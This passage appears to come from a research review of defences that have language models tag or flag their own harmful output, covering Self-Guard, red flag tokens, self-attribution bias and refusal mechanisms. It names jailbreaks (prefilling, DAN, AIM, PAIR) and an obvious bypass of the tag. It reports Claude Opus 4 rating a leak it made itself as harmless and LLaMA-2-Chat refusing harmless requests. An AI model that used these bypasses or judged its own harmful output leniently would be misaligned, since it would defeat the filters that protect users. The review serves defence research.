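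Zhang and colleagues also attacked the grader itself, searching for suffixes that made the token "0" more likely. None of these prompts got past the defence. But 0 means "safe" on the malicious scale and "dangerous" on the benign scale, so a suffix that pushes both grades towards 0 partly cancels its own effect. An attack that pushed the two grades in opposite directions would be a harder test.

### Recognition and production inside the model

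The gap between judging and answering could arise because models use partly separate mechanisms for the two. Two further findings by Zhao and colleagues about the harmfulness signal in models' internal states support this explanation. When Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 needlessly refused harmless prompts, the signal still correctly classed 100%, 78.5% and 91.6% of those prompts, respectively, as harmless. After fine-tuning on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, models began to accept new harmful requests, but the signal on those requests barely changed.

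That is encouraging for a provider who lets customers fine-tune a model, provided the filter reads the internal signal. A written tag is less certain to survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's output and the tag is part of that output.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested the separation more directly by deleting weights. They first collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen 2.5 models. With L as the negative log-probability of such an answer, they gave each weight W the score

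I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the examples. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −I(W), so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps the model produce the harmful answer. They computed a similar importance score on ordinary instructions, spared the weights that mattered there, and set the remaining harmful-answer weights to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the 8-billion-parameter model.

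After the deletion, the models produced much less harmful content, even when the researchers both prefilled a compliant opening and disabled refusal. The models could still largely tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with them. At first they tended to refuse these questions too, so Orgad and colleagues had to prefill the start of the reply to show that the models still had these abilities. The weights for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harmful content hardly overlapped, and deleting the weights for either production or refusal left the other intact.

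So recognising harm and producing it are separable in these models. The deleted weights are necessary for producing harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all. Deleting them also had side effects, including more needless refusals and somewhat worse instruction-following.

The finding removes one possible objection to tags, that a model must stop recognising harm in order to write something harmful. It doesn't show that a model can still recognise harm during a jailbreak. A jailbreak changes the model's internal states but not its weights, and one prompt can disturb several mechanisms at once.

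### Leniency towards the model's own text

A model that recognises harm well might still judge text it has just written too leniently. Studies often ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's, and find that it favours its own. Much of that preference may be an artefact. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares such choices with similar ones in which none of the answers is the judge's own, and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to the judge's uncertainty, though some bias remains. However, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that when a model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models were more inclined than weaker ones to prefer their own. That result concerns factual mistakes rather than dangerous content.

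Two studies of harm ratings found little favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, shows no strong pattern of judges rating their own model family more leniently. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models acting as mental-health counsellors, had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-judge answers that GPT-4o mini had already rated. If each judge favoured its own family, their disagreements should have shown a pattern, but they agreed at similar rates on GPT-3.5's answers (60%) and Gemini 2.5's (62%). For five of the eight counsellor models, agreement was close to chance, so in a field as subtle as mental-health counselling, a harmfulness label may depend heavily on which model assigns it.

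In these comparisons the judge is given the text to read, whereas a model that adds a tag at the end of its answer labels text it has just written in the same turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. A model rated the same piece of work in three settings: in the turn where it produced the work, in reply to a follow-up question, and in a new conversation where the work appeared in the user's message.

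In one experiment, models wrote patches for software faults and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers ran the software's tests to check which patches worked, then scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in reply to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn as writing the patch. Compared with the new conversation, ratings in the other two settings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

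The safety ratings shifted in the same direction. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch in which they had followed a planted instruction to write insecure code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself earlier. Shifts towards greater severity were five to ten times rarer. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

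Telling the model that it had written the work made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the text's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the text. This probably explains why the harm-rating studies found so little. It also limits what the second query can show about tags, because Phute and colleagues gave the answer to a fresh copy of the model in a new prompt, which avoids the bias, while an end tag uses the arrangement with the lowest AUROC.

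The leniency may not carry over to trained tags. Khullar and colleagues studied code and the actions of software agents more than answers to jailbreaks, and their models had no training in labelling their own output. Tag training might correct the bias, but only a test on the model's own fresh answers would show whether it had. When the models in their study rated patches by another model, the AUROC was 0.99 in all three arrangements. A developer who tests a tag on a stored collection of harmful texts could therefore overestimate how well it works and set the threshold too high.

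Moving the answer into a new conversation avoids most of the problem and keeps the attacker's prompt away from the judge. But the model then has to process the whole answer again, whereas a tag in the same turn adds only a few tokens.

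## Training a model to end each answer with a harmful or harmless tag

Training might correct a model's leniency towards the answer it has just written. The main experiment with trained end tags is Self-Guard, which Wang and colleagues posted in October 2023 and published in final form in June 2024. They trained three models, all from 2023 and with only 7 billion parameters, so the experiment is now dated. Two were versions of Vicuna, a chat model with little safety training. The third was LLaMA-2-Chat, whose developers had trained it to refuse harmful requests, including some jailbreaks.

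### The two training stages

Wang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. It first learned what "harmful" and "harmless" mean, then learned to put one of the two tags after every answer.

The first stage uses Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity scores. The researchers took the 3,500 most toxic comments as harmful examples and 3,500 random comments with a score of zero as harmless ones. They gave a language model each comment with its label and asked it to explain the label. In each training example, the model being trained is given a comment and has to produce the explanation, then conclude that the comment is harmful or harmless. GPT-3.5 checked 200 of the explanations and rated 187 as supporting the label and the other 13 as incomplete.

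Toxicity is a rough measure of the harm that matters in jailbreaks. An insult is toxic but doesn't help anyone do something dangerous, while instructions for making a weapon may contain no toxic language. The training examples also come only from the two ends of the toxicity scale, so the model isn't trained on borderline cases.

The second stage uses questions and answers. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 1,200 harmful questions and removed any that closely resembled each other or the planned test questions, leaving 447. To get harmful answers, they jailbroke a language model by telling it to start with "Absolutely! Here's", then deleted the word "Absolutely" from the answers. They added 447 harmless questions and answers from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, apparently choosing questions worded similarly to the harmful ones. The similar wording should make it harder for the model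 to choose a tag from keywords alone. They then put the correct tag after each answer.

Both stages use the standard loss for fine-tuning a language model:

L = − Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}).

In the second stage, x is the standing instruction and the question, and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the answer, followed by those of the tag. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each correct token, given everything before it.

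The training objective sums over the tokens of both the answer and the tag. The tags are four or five tokens long, so after a 300-token answer the tag makes up less than 2% of the terms. The second stage therefore mostly trains the model to write answers like those in the data, half of which are detailed answers to harmful questions.

The model trained on the first set of examples once and the second set ten times. At 32 examples per update, this took only about 500 updates, and four consumer graphics cards were enough.

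### Nine published jailbreaks

For their first test, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions from HarmfulQ, an existing set of harmful questions. They asked each question once plainly and once inside each of nine published jailbreaks, which gave 2,000 answers per model. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a specific answer and, where there was a tag, labelled it harmless. The "reminder" column of the table gives results for Vicuna 1.5 with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no tag training.

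| Attack | Vicuna 1.1 | With tag | Vicuna 1.5 | With reminder | With tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Start with "Hello" | 61.0% | 3.5% | 38.0% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Start with "Absolutely! Here's" | 93.0% | 6.0% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 6.5% |
| Use simple words | 88.5% | 9.5% | 93.0% | 80.5% | 12.0% |
| Long list of banned phrases | 62.5% | 5.0% | 71.0% | 39.0% | 3.5% |
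| Never write "sorry" | 25.0% | 6.5% | 72.0% | 29.0% | 6.0% |
| Hidden among random questions | 42.0% | 5.0% | 54.5% | 31.5% | 7.5% |
| Hidden among fixed questions | 55.0% | 5.5% | 62.5% | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| DAN (role play) | 30.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| AIM (role play) | 92.0% | 3.0% | 68.5% | 76.0% | 7.5% |
| Average | 61.10% | 5.20% | 57.80% | 41.85% | 7.15% |

The reminder did as well as the tag on plain questions but worse against jailbreaks. Four of the nine jailbreaks worked at least 40% of the time against the reminder, while none worked more than 12% of the time against the tag.

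The tag also evened out the attacks' success rates, which ranged from 17% to 93% on Vicuna 1.5 without it and from 3.5% to 12% with it, close to the 5% for plain questions. With 200 questions per row, many of the remaining differences could be chance. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals therefore had little effect on the tag, as the theoretical argument for tags predicts. The training prompts did not contain these jailbreaks, so the model was not simply recognising attacks it had seen in training.

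However, all nine jailbreaks are designed to prevent refusals. They dictate how the answer begins, ban apologetic phrases, hide the question among others or give the model an unscrupulous persona, and none mentions a tag. The test questions may also have been fairly easy for the model to label, because Wang and colleagues generated their training questions with a method similar to the one used to create HarmfulQ.

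The defence let through 143 answers on Vicuna 1.5. All were tagged "harmless", and many of the tags were arguably correct. When a user asked how to make intolerant views more widely accepted, for example, Vicuna 1.1 recommended empathy, active listening and logical arguments. The automatic count treats that answer as a successful attack because the question was harmful.

Three PhD students reviewed these 143 answers along with 88 that LLaMA-2-Chat, without tag training, had given in the same test. They agreed about 95% of the time. Before the review, the attack success rate was 7.15% for Vicuna and 4.4% for LLaMA-2-Chat. After the reviewers excluded the answers they judged harmless, the rates differed by only 0.3 percentage points. They must therefore have judged at least 49 of Vicuna's 143 answers harmless, so its true failure rate was probably below 5%.

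That makes the result better than the headline figure, but the review covered only answers the filter would have released, so it does not show how many of the blocked answers were harmless. The researchers also did not report a similar correction for Vicuna without the tag, whose 57.80% may include harmless replies too.

### Jailbreaks collected from the internet

The second test was broader. It used 666 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from the internet, and 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. The average attack success rate fell from 56.13% to 38.15% on Vicuna 1.1 and from 44.71% to 28.90% on Vicuna 1.5. These much smaller improvements conceal very different results across the categories, as the figures for Vicuna 1.5 show:

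| Category | Without tag | With tag |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 38.2% | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 45.3% | 1.2% |
| Illegal activity | 34.6% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech | 49.1% | 2.4% |
| Physical harm | 44.9% | 2.7% |
| Privacy violation | 47.3% | 2.9% |
| Government decisions | 47.9% | 12.4% |
| Economic harm | 49.2% | 29.2% |
| Pornography | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Legal opinion | 38.2% | 59.6% |
| Financial advice | 45.9% | 68.8% |
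| Political lobbying | 60.6% | 73.6% |
| Health consultation | 38.3% | 75.0% |

In the first seven categories, the average success rate fell from about 44% to 3.5%. Wang and colleagues seem to count these categories as the harmful ones, since averaging them gives the results they report for harmful categories alone. For clearly harmful questions, this test therefore supports the result of the first, using a much larger and more varied set of jailbreaks.

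The policy restricted most requests in the other categories for different reasons. A model that answers a question about a medical symptom and adds "harmless" has applied the tag as it learned to, even if the provider doesn't want it to give medical advice. The economic harm category lies in between. Under a DAN jailbreak, Vicuna 1.1 tagged advice on predicting sports results for betting as harmless, but tagged a guide to setting up a gambling site as harmful, even though the guide included advice to obtain licences and comply with regulations. It isn't clear that either answer would do more damage.

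Success rates rose in the last five categories, probably in large part because the second training stage made the model more willing to answer. Scoring could also account for part of the increase, if some refusals with a "harmless" tag counted as successful attacks. The label's meaning doesn't explain the increase. If the tag merely failed to apply to health questions, their rate should have stayed near 38%, but it nearly doubled.

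### What each stage contributes

Wang and colleagues repeated both tests without the first stage. They also tried adding examples from six of the restricted categories to that stage, taken from datasets of legal, financial, medical, political, government and sexual text.

| Model and test | Second stage only | Both stages | Both, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.1, first test | 9.75% | 5.20% | Not reported |
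| Vicuna 1.5, first test | 18.85% | 7.15% | Not reported |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, first test | 4.00% | 4.80% | Not reported |
| Vicuna 1.1, second test | 46.23% | 38.15% | 8.63% |
| Vicuna 1.5, second test | 34.54% | 28.90% | 9.96% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, second test | 41.25% | 36.90% | 4.68% |

The second stage is necessary. Models trained only on the first stage never ended their answers with a tag, even though they were instructed to. The first stage has no examples of a model labelling its own answer, and models of this size did not follow the instruction without being trained to do so.

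The second stage also produced most of the reduction in the success rate. On Vicuna 1.5 it lowered the rate in the first test from 57.80% to 18.85%, using only 894 examples. A model could hardly learn what harm is in general from so few examples, so it must already have been able to recognise much of it. This agrees with the evidence that unmodified models often still recognise harm when they fail to refuse.

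The first stage then cut the remaining success rate by more than half on Vicuna 1.5 and by nearly half on Vicuna 1.1. It did not help LLaMA-2-Chat in the first test, where the success rate rose by 16 answers out of 2,000. LLaMA-2-Chat may have had little to learn from toxic comments after its earlier safety training. In the second test, though, the first stage improved the results of all three models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

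Adding examples from the restricted categories had the largest effect in the second test, bringing the average below 10% for every model. Developers can therefore use the same tag to enforce other rules, such as stopping a customer-service model from giving legal advice. But the researchers chose the extra examples after seeing which categories had failed, and they tested the new models on those same categories. A provider would have to anticipate which categories need extra examples.

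With these examples, "harmful" also comes to mean "forbidden by this provider". That is useful for a company with a narrow product, but a general assistant that labels medical questions as harmful would be much less helpful. Wang and colleagues do not report separate over-refusal results for the models with the added examples, so it is unknown whether getting below 10% made the models refuse more harmless requests.

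### Whether the training weakens refusals

Self-Guard's second stage may weaken the refusals the tag is meant to back up, because it trains the model on 447 harmful questions with compliant answers. Zhao and colleagues made models accept new harmful requests with fewer such examples. Wang and colleagues regard the compliance as part of the design.

Tag training seems to have weakened the refusals of LLaMA-2-Chat, which was already safety-trained, in the second test, at least until Wang and colleagues added examples from the restricted categories. They found that the original LLaMA-2-Chat resisted attacks much better than Vicuna 1.5 with the tag, so the attack success rate must have been well below Vicuna's 28.90%. After tag training, it was 36.90%. In the first test, the rate for LLaMA-2-Chat was 4.4% without tag training and 4.80% with it, so the tag brought no measurable benefit there either.

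Some of this could be due to the prompts. The standing instruction for the tagged models asks for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", which may encourage compliance even without any training. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training. The results would have been more informative if they showed how often the tagged models refused and how often they wrote a harmful answer that the filter then blocked.

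In one published example, Vicuna 1.1 was asked how to get into someone else's online accounts and told to start its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". The original model gave vague advice about guessing the login details. The tagged version described stolen devices, keyloggers and phishing pages, then added "harmful". A filter would hide this answer from the user. But on a downloaded copy without a filter, the tagged model is more useful to an attacker than the original, although Wang and colleagues say they want to make open-source models safer. One example can't establish how often the answers become more harmful, but the training data gives us reason to expect that they would.

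### Needless refusals and general ability

Weaker refusals benefit ordinary users, since LLaMA-2-Chat often refused harmless requests. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill a Python process, on the grounds that one should treat all living beings with respect. Wang and colleagues measured such refusals with XSTest, which contains 200 safe questions that can look dangerous. They also wrapped 200 ordinary Alpaca questions in AIM, a jailbreak that has the model play an amoral chatbot.

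On XSTest, tag training reduced LLaMA-2-Chat's refusal rate from 34.5% to 16.5%. The original model refused 72% when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. On Alpaca questions inside the AIM jailbreak prompt, tag training reduced LLaMA-2-Chat's refusal rate from 38.5% to 1.5%. Vicuna versions 1.1 and 1.5 had much less room for improvement, since both refused only 6.5% of XSTest questions before tag training. The rate fell to 5.5% for version 1.1 and rose to 8% for version 1.5.

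These results are encouraging, but it is unclear what they include. The paper defines the refusal rate as the share of questions the model rejects, without specifying whether a full answer mistakenly tagged "harmful" counts as a rejection. If it doesn't, the figures leave out the needless blocking that a tag introduces, and the study gives no false positive rate for the tag.

After the training, LLaMA-2-Chat did not refuse to explain how to open a beer, but it told the user to twist a crown cap off by hand and to use a bottle opener on a screw top. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such answers are not always accurate.

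The trained models' scores stayed within 1% of the original models' on four benchmarks of general ability, which covered school science, common sense, academic subjects and common misconceptions. This is good evidence that the training did not damage the models' knowledge. But the benchmarks have the model choose or rank given answers, so they don't measure whether it still writes good long answers or how often it would wrongly tag them.

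### Comparison with separate classifiers

Using the prompts collected from the internet, Wang and colleagues also compared the tag with three separate safety filters from 2023: OpenAI's moderation service, OpenChatKit's moderation model, and NeMo Guardrails. In the harmful categories, OpenChatKit's model reduced the attack success rate by about 8 percentage points on both versions of Vicuna, and NeMo Guardrails reduced it by about 2. The tag reduced it by 47.2 points on Vicuna 1.1 and 40.4 on Vicuna 1.5.

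The comparison favours the tag, partly because the researchers had recently trained the model on harmful questions and answers. It is weak evidence of how the tag would perform against a current classifier, and it does not show how many harmless answers each filter blocked.

Wang and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-3.5, so they used the tagged Vicuna 1.1 as a separate classifier to judge GPT-3.5's answers. It reduced the success rate in the harmful categories by 42.9 points, compared with 8.4 for OpenChatKit and 4.6 for OpenAI. That is about as large as its effect on Vicuna's own answers, so it may not matter whether the model labels its own answer.

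This suggests that much of the improvement came from the training data rather than from self-labelling. A developer could apparently train a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way and run it beside the main model, without changing the main model's refusals. The self-applied tag's remaining advantage is that it needs less compute. To measure any advantage in accuracy, researchers would need to train a self-tagging model and a separate classifier on the same data and have both judge the same answers.

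### What Wang and colleagues left untested

The study's biggest gap is that it didn't test adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues recognise that the tag is the system's weak point, and they tried replacing it with secret words, but only against the same nine jailbreaks. They didn't try telling the model to write "harmless" after every answer, which is an obvious first attempt for an attacker who knows about the tag. The uniformly low success rates in the first test therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

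The researchers also left out attacks that use other languages or ciphers, explaining that 7-billion-parameter models at the time worked well in only one language. That was a sensible choice in 2023, but today's models can read and write many languages and codes. The training examples are in English, so a model might not reliably tag its answers to questions in other languages.

The defence could work better or worse in larger models. Among the models Ding and colleagues tested, larger ones generally recognised disguised requests more often, which should make labelling easier. But larger models usually have more refusal training to lose, and their harmful answers are more likely to be useful in practice. Both tests consist of single questions, so they don't show whether the tag would detect harm that a user assembles over several turns.

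### Later comparisons and a successor

Later comparisons of defences tend to include the untrained second query rather than the trained tag. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assembles 29 defences for a benchmark. Its survey of the field describes the second query but does not mention Self-Guard. *Self-Guard: Defending Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shares the name but presents a different method, which begins by placing safety reminders before and after the user's prompt.

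The closest recent figures come from *SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests. Nine jailbreaks succeeded 17.78% of the time on average against Llama 3.1 8B when it evaluated itself without tag training. Success rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 44%, a much wider spread than Self-Guard showed, although the attacks, questions and models were all different. Self-evaluation was also the slowest of the defences tested against these attacks. A classifier called Prompt Guard stopped every attack but scored zero on every measure of usefulness for safe prompts, apparently because it blocked them all. Self-Guard's missing false positive rate is a serious omission because a defence can stop every attack and still be useless if it also blocks safe prompts.

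*Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer successor to the trained tag, for models that reason before answering. The model ends each reasoning step with a "safe", "unsafe" or "rethink" label, and also labels its final answer. The system hides unsafe text from the user. A larger reasoning model produced the training examples, and a separate guard model helped assign the labels.

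Zhu and colleagues added a loss that applies only to the labels. If the model gives the correct label a probability of a and the opposite label a probability of b, this loss is

−log σ(log a − log b) = −log(a/(a + b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, for instance, a/(a + b) is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29. Unlike Self-Guard's loss, this term doesn't become a tiny part of the total when the answer is long. The method also avoids teaching the model to comply with harmful requests, since the model can notice a problem while reasoning and then refuse.

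On Vicuna 1.5 7B, which Wang and colleagues had also used, this training cut the success rate of attacks with rewritten requests from 52% to 4%, and of attacks with optimised suffixes from 28% to 0%. Across five other models, the highest remaining rates were 11% for rewritten requests and 5% for optimised suffixes, both on Mistral 7B. However, the tests used only static attacks. The models had also learned to reason and refuse as well as to label, so the results don't show how much the labels contributed. Zhu and colleagues did not include Self-Guard in their comparison of defences.

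## Training a model to flag harm while it is still writing

A model trained with Self-Guard writes its tag only after the whole answer, and the training also teaches it to comply with harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a red flag token. They added a new token that ordinary text doesn't use to the model's vocabulary, and trained the model to make it probable wherever harmful text has begun or is about to begin. The training is meant to leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

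An early version of the work, *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*, appeared at a 2025 workshop. It argues that refusal training may leave the model open to attacks that make an agreeable first word likely. The flag doesn't depend on the first word because it can appear at any position.

### One training step

The training data consist of harmful requests with harmful continuations, and benign requests with ordinary answers. An unchanged copy of the original model serves as a reference. For a harmful request x with the continuation y_1 … y_n, a training step works as follows:

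1. The program picks a random position i in the continuation.
2. It raises the probability of the flag at the positions up to i.
3. It inserts the flag at i and compares the model's predictions for the rest of the text with those of the original model, which sees the same text without the flag. It penalises any difference.
4. On benign answers, it penalises any difference from the original model.

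The penalties in steps 3 and 4 are KL divergences. A KL divergence D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. With p for the model in training and p₀ for the original, the three parts of the loss are

L_flag = − Σ_{k ≤ i} log p(flag | x, y_1 … y_{k−1}),

L_after = D between p(rest | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}, flag) and p₀(rest | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}),

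L_benign = D between p(answer | x) and p₀(answer | x).

Xhonneux and colleagues used the same weights for all three of their models:

L = 3 L_flag + L_after + 8 L_benign.

The model should flag harmful text, continue writing as it would have without the flag, and leave benign answers unchanged. The last of these goals carries the most weight in training.

If the model gives the flag a probability of 0.1 at one position in a harmful answer, that position adds 3 × 2.30 = 6.9 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.67. The settings also list a cutoff of 0.15 for this part of the loss. If training stops raising the probability once the loss at a position falls to the cutoff, as such cutoffs usually work, the target probability is about 0.86.

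The flag is trained at all positions up to i, rather than only at i, because the model can't tell from the text which position the program picked. If the program picks positions uniformly in a continuation of 100 tokens, this trains the first position every time, the 51st half the time and the last only once in a hundred. The model therefore gets more practice at flagging early harm than harm that follows a long harmless opening.

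The starting point also varied by model. Training skipped the first 16 tokens of the answer for Mistral and none for Phi. For Llama, one version of the paper lists 16 and another lists 0. Skipping the opening keeps the flag from becoming a judgement on the request, but a provider then can't rely on a flag in the first 16 tokens.

L_after most clearly separates this method from related ones. Self-Guard's loss rewards the model for writing the harmful answer word by word. No term in this method does that, so the model should keep roughly the refusals it already had. The refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues also lack a term like L_after, which Xhonneux and colleagues argue hurts the model's usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues also avoided the preference-based training used for the reset token, because it might make harmful text more likely before the reset.

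A false flag should therefore do little damage to the text itself. A program that ignores the flag can delete it, and the answer that follows should read like one from the original model.

### What the flag's probability means

The provider reads the flag's probability instead of waiting for the model to write the flag. This makes a large difference when the probability is low. If the flag has a probability of 0.001 at each of 300 positions in an answer, the model will write it at least once in only about 26% of such answers. A filter with a threshold just under 0.001 flags every such answer at the first position.

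The thresholds that Xhonneux and colleagues used, 0.001 and 0.01, are surprisingly low for a token trained towards a probability near 1, and the loss gives part of the explanation. Take a piece of text that could come from either kind of training example, with a chance h that it is harmful. Assume equally many examples of each kind, ignore the cutoff and L_after, and suppose that moving probability p to the flag in a benign answer costs −log(1 − p), which is the KL divergence when the original model's probabilities serve as the weights. The average loss is then

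−3h log p − 8(1 − h) log(1 − p),

and it is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = 3h / (8(1 − h)).

At h = 50%, the best value of p is 27%, so the weights bias the model against flagging, but p is still far above 0.001. In this idealised model, a threshold of 0.001 would flag any text with more than about a 0.3% chance of being harmful, and a threshold of 0.01 any text with more than about a 2.6% chance.

The probabilities probably don't mean what the formula says, because no real provider would want a filter that cautious if they did. In harmless text the flag's probability probably sits far below 0.001, and an attack that differs from the training examples raises it only part of the way towards 1. The threshold then separates two groups of answers, and a reading of 0.001 shouldn't be taken as a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm.

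The following invented answers show what a threshold or a bias does. The bias here is 3, which multiplies the odds of the flag by about 20.

| Answer | Highest flag probability | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 | Probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.0002 | Pass | Pass | 0.4% |
| Advice on storing bleach safely | 0.004 | Pass | Flag | 7.5% |
| Disguised weapon instructions | 0.006 | Pass | Flag | 10.8% |
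| Plain weapon instructions | 0.7 | Flag | Flag | 97.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 catches the disguised instructions but also blocks the advice on bleach. A threshold of 0.005 would separate the two. Adding the bias and keeping the threshold at 0.01 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.0005 without the bias, so the provider gains nothing from using both. The bias is instead useful when the provider wants the model to write the flag more often.

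Neither adjustment changes how the answers rank by score. If the disguised instructions had scored 0.003, below the advice on bleach, any threshold that caught them would also have blocked the advice, and only better training could have fixed that.

Since the three models needed different thresholds, a provider has to set one for each model and probably reset it after every update. A simple way is to collect, say, 1,000 harmless answers, record the highest flag probability in each, and put the threshold where only ten exceed it. This sets the false positive rate at about 1% for answers like those in the sample. Measuring how many harmful answers the filter will catch requires a second sample, ideally of answers from successful jailbreaks.

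### The experiments and their scoring

Xhonneux and colleagues trained instruction-following versions of three small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be stored separately and attached later. Each training run fitted on a single graphics processor.

The harmful requests came from the training part of HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks and defences, and each was paired with 32 continuations. This should make it harder for the model to tie the flag to one wording. The benign data had 5,000 samples. The main tests used 159 harmful prompts.

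With 159 prompts, each one counts for about 0.6 percentage points. If a defence failed on eight of them, or 5%, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, so small differences between methods mean little. The training and test requests also both come from HarmBench and are similar in style. Requests for kinds of harm that HarmBench doesn't cover would be a harder test. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that what the flag means depends on the data.

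Either a refusal or a flag counted as a successful defence. This is a fair measure of what reaches the user, but it doesn't separate the effect of flagging from the effect of refusing. A model that refuses 90% of the time and flags half of its remaining answers scores 95%, the same as a model with a much better flag that refuses half the time and flags 90% of the rest.

The flag is easy to count because its probability either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, whereas a human or another model often has to judge whether an answer amounts to a refusal or to real help with something harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues still used GPT-4o to judge whether a question and response looked like "the start of a harmful answer" and, in a separate check of usefulness, whether a response looked like the start of a reasonable one. These questions suit short openings better than long answers in which the harm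 comes late.

### Prefilling and rewritten requests

The red flag token seems best suited to defending against prefilling attacks, because it is normally trained on harmful answers that are already under way. Step 2 trains the flag at positions where the model has just read several harmful words, and it makes no difference whether the model or an attacker wrote them.

The filter also scores prefilled words, so if an attacker prefills 20 tokens of weapon instructions, the filter has 20 chances to block the request. A bland opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" reveals less, but the training also covers harm that is about to begin, and the filter keeps checking as the answer continues.

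The results agree with this. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the method as robust to prefilling and to PAIR, the automatic rewriting attack. The PAIR result is perhaps more informative because it fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harm PAIR hides in a request becomes visible again in the answer.

In their usual form, both attacks are designed to get a harmful answer, not specifically to keep the flag's probability low. An attacker who knew about the filter would certainly try to do both. Attacks with full access to the weights did much better, although the trained models still resisted them better than the original models did.

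### Up to 16 samples of the same request

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an attacker can send the same request many times and keep any answer that isn't a refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with up to 16 samples per request and report that the flag gives a stronger defence against such attacks. They attribute this to the filter evaluating every answer, not just the prompt.

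In an invented example, a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time. Without a filter, an attacker who makes 16 attempts has an 81.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If a filter catches 95% of harmful answers, and its misses are independent, the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.5% for a single attempt and 7.7% for 16 attempts.

Misses may not be independent, however. The filter might catch every harmful answer to 95% of the requests and none to the other 5%. An attacker who tries 16 times then succeeds on only 4.1% of requests overall, which looks better than the 7.7% for independent misses. But for the requests that the filter misses, the success rate is still 81.5%, the same as with no filter. Two filters with the same true positive rate can therefore perform quite differently under repeated sampling, and an average over requests can hide a topic on which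 the flag never works, while results for each request would show it.

### Adversarial training and a flag in a fixed place

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the flag with the original models and with two other defences. One was continuous adversarial training, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Continuous adversarial training changes those numbers slightly to make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Changing the numbers directly takes much less computation than searching for words that have the same effect, and the training also makes the model more resistant to attacks made of ordinary text.

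Adversarial training and the red flag token complemented each other. Together they made the model more robust and kept it useful. This makes sense because adversarial training reduces how often the model writes a harmful answer, and the flag catches some of those that remain. The result also suggests that the flag adds some protection that adversarial training doesn't provide.

The other comparison, with a flag in a fixed place, is more informative about flagging during the answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that putthe harmfulness token in the first position made it significantly less effective at detecting harm, probably because the model has seen only the request at that point. The token also comes before any prefilled words, so the model makes its judgement before seeing the most obvious evidence of an attack.

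These comparisons don't include an end tag trained on the same data. Including one would show how much accuracy, if any, a provider loses by checking during the answer rather than at the end. Xhonneux and colleagues discuss Self-Guard, but mainly to contrast its design with theirs.

### Effects on ordinary use

Xhonneux and colleagues report a minimal effect on the models' usefulness. This is plausible because the heaviest term in the loss penalises any change to benign answers. They also checked that the adapter doesn't interfere with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B solved 61.0% of them without the adapter and 62.2% with it, compared with 24.1% before this training. With the adapter applied at double strength, it solved 59.4%.

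Like Self-Guard's benchmarks, these scores don't measure how often the filter would withhold a good answer. A model could solve a problem correctly and still give the flag a probability of 0.002 somewhere in the solution, which is enough to block the solution at a threshold of 0.001. Harmless requests that come close to harmful topics, such as questions about medicines or computer security, would be the most useful test of this.

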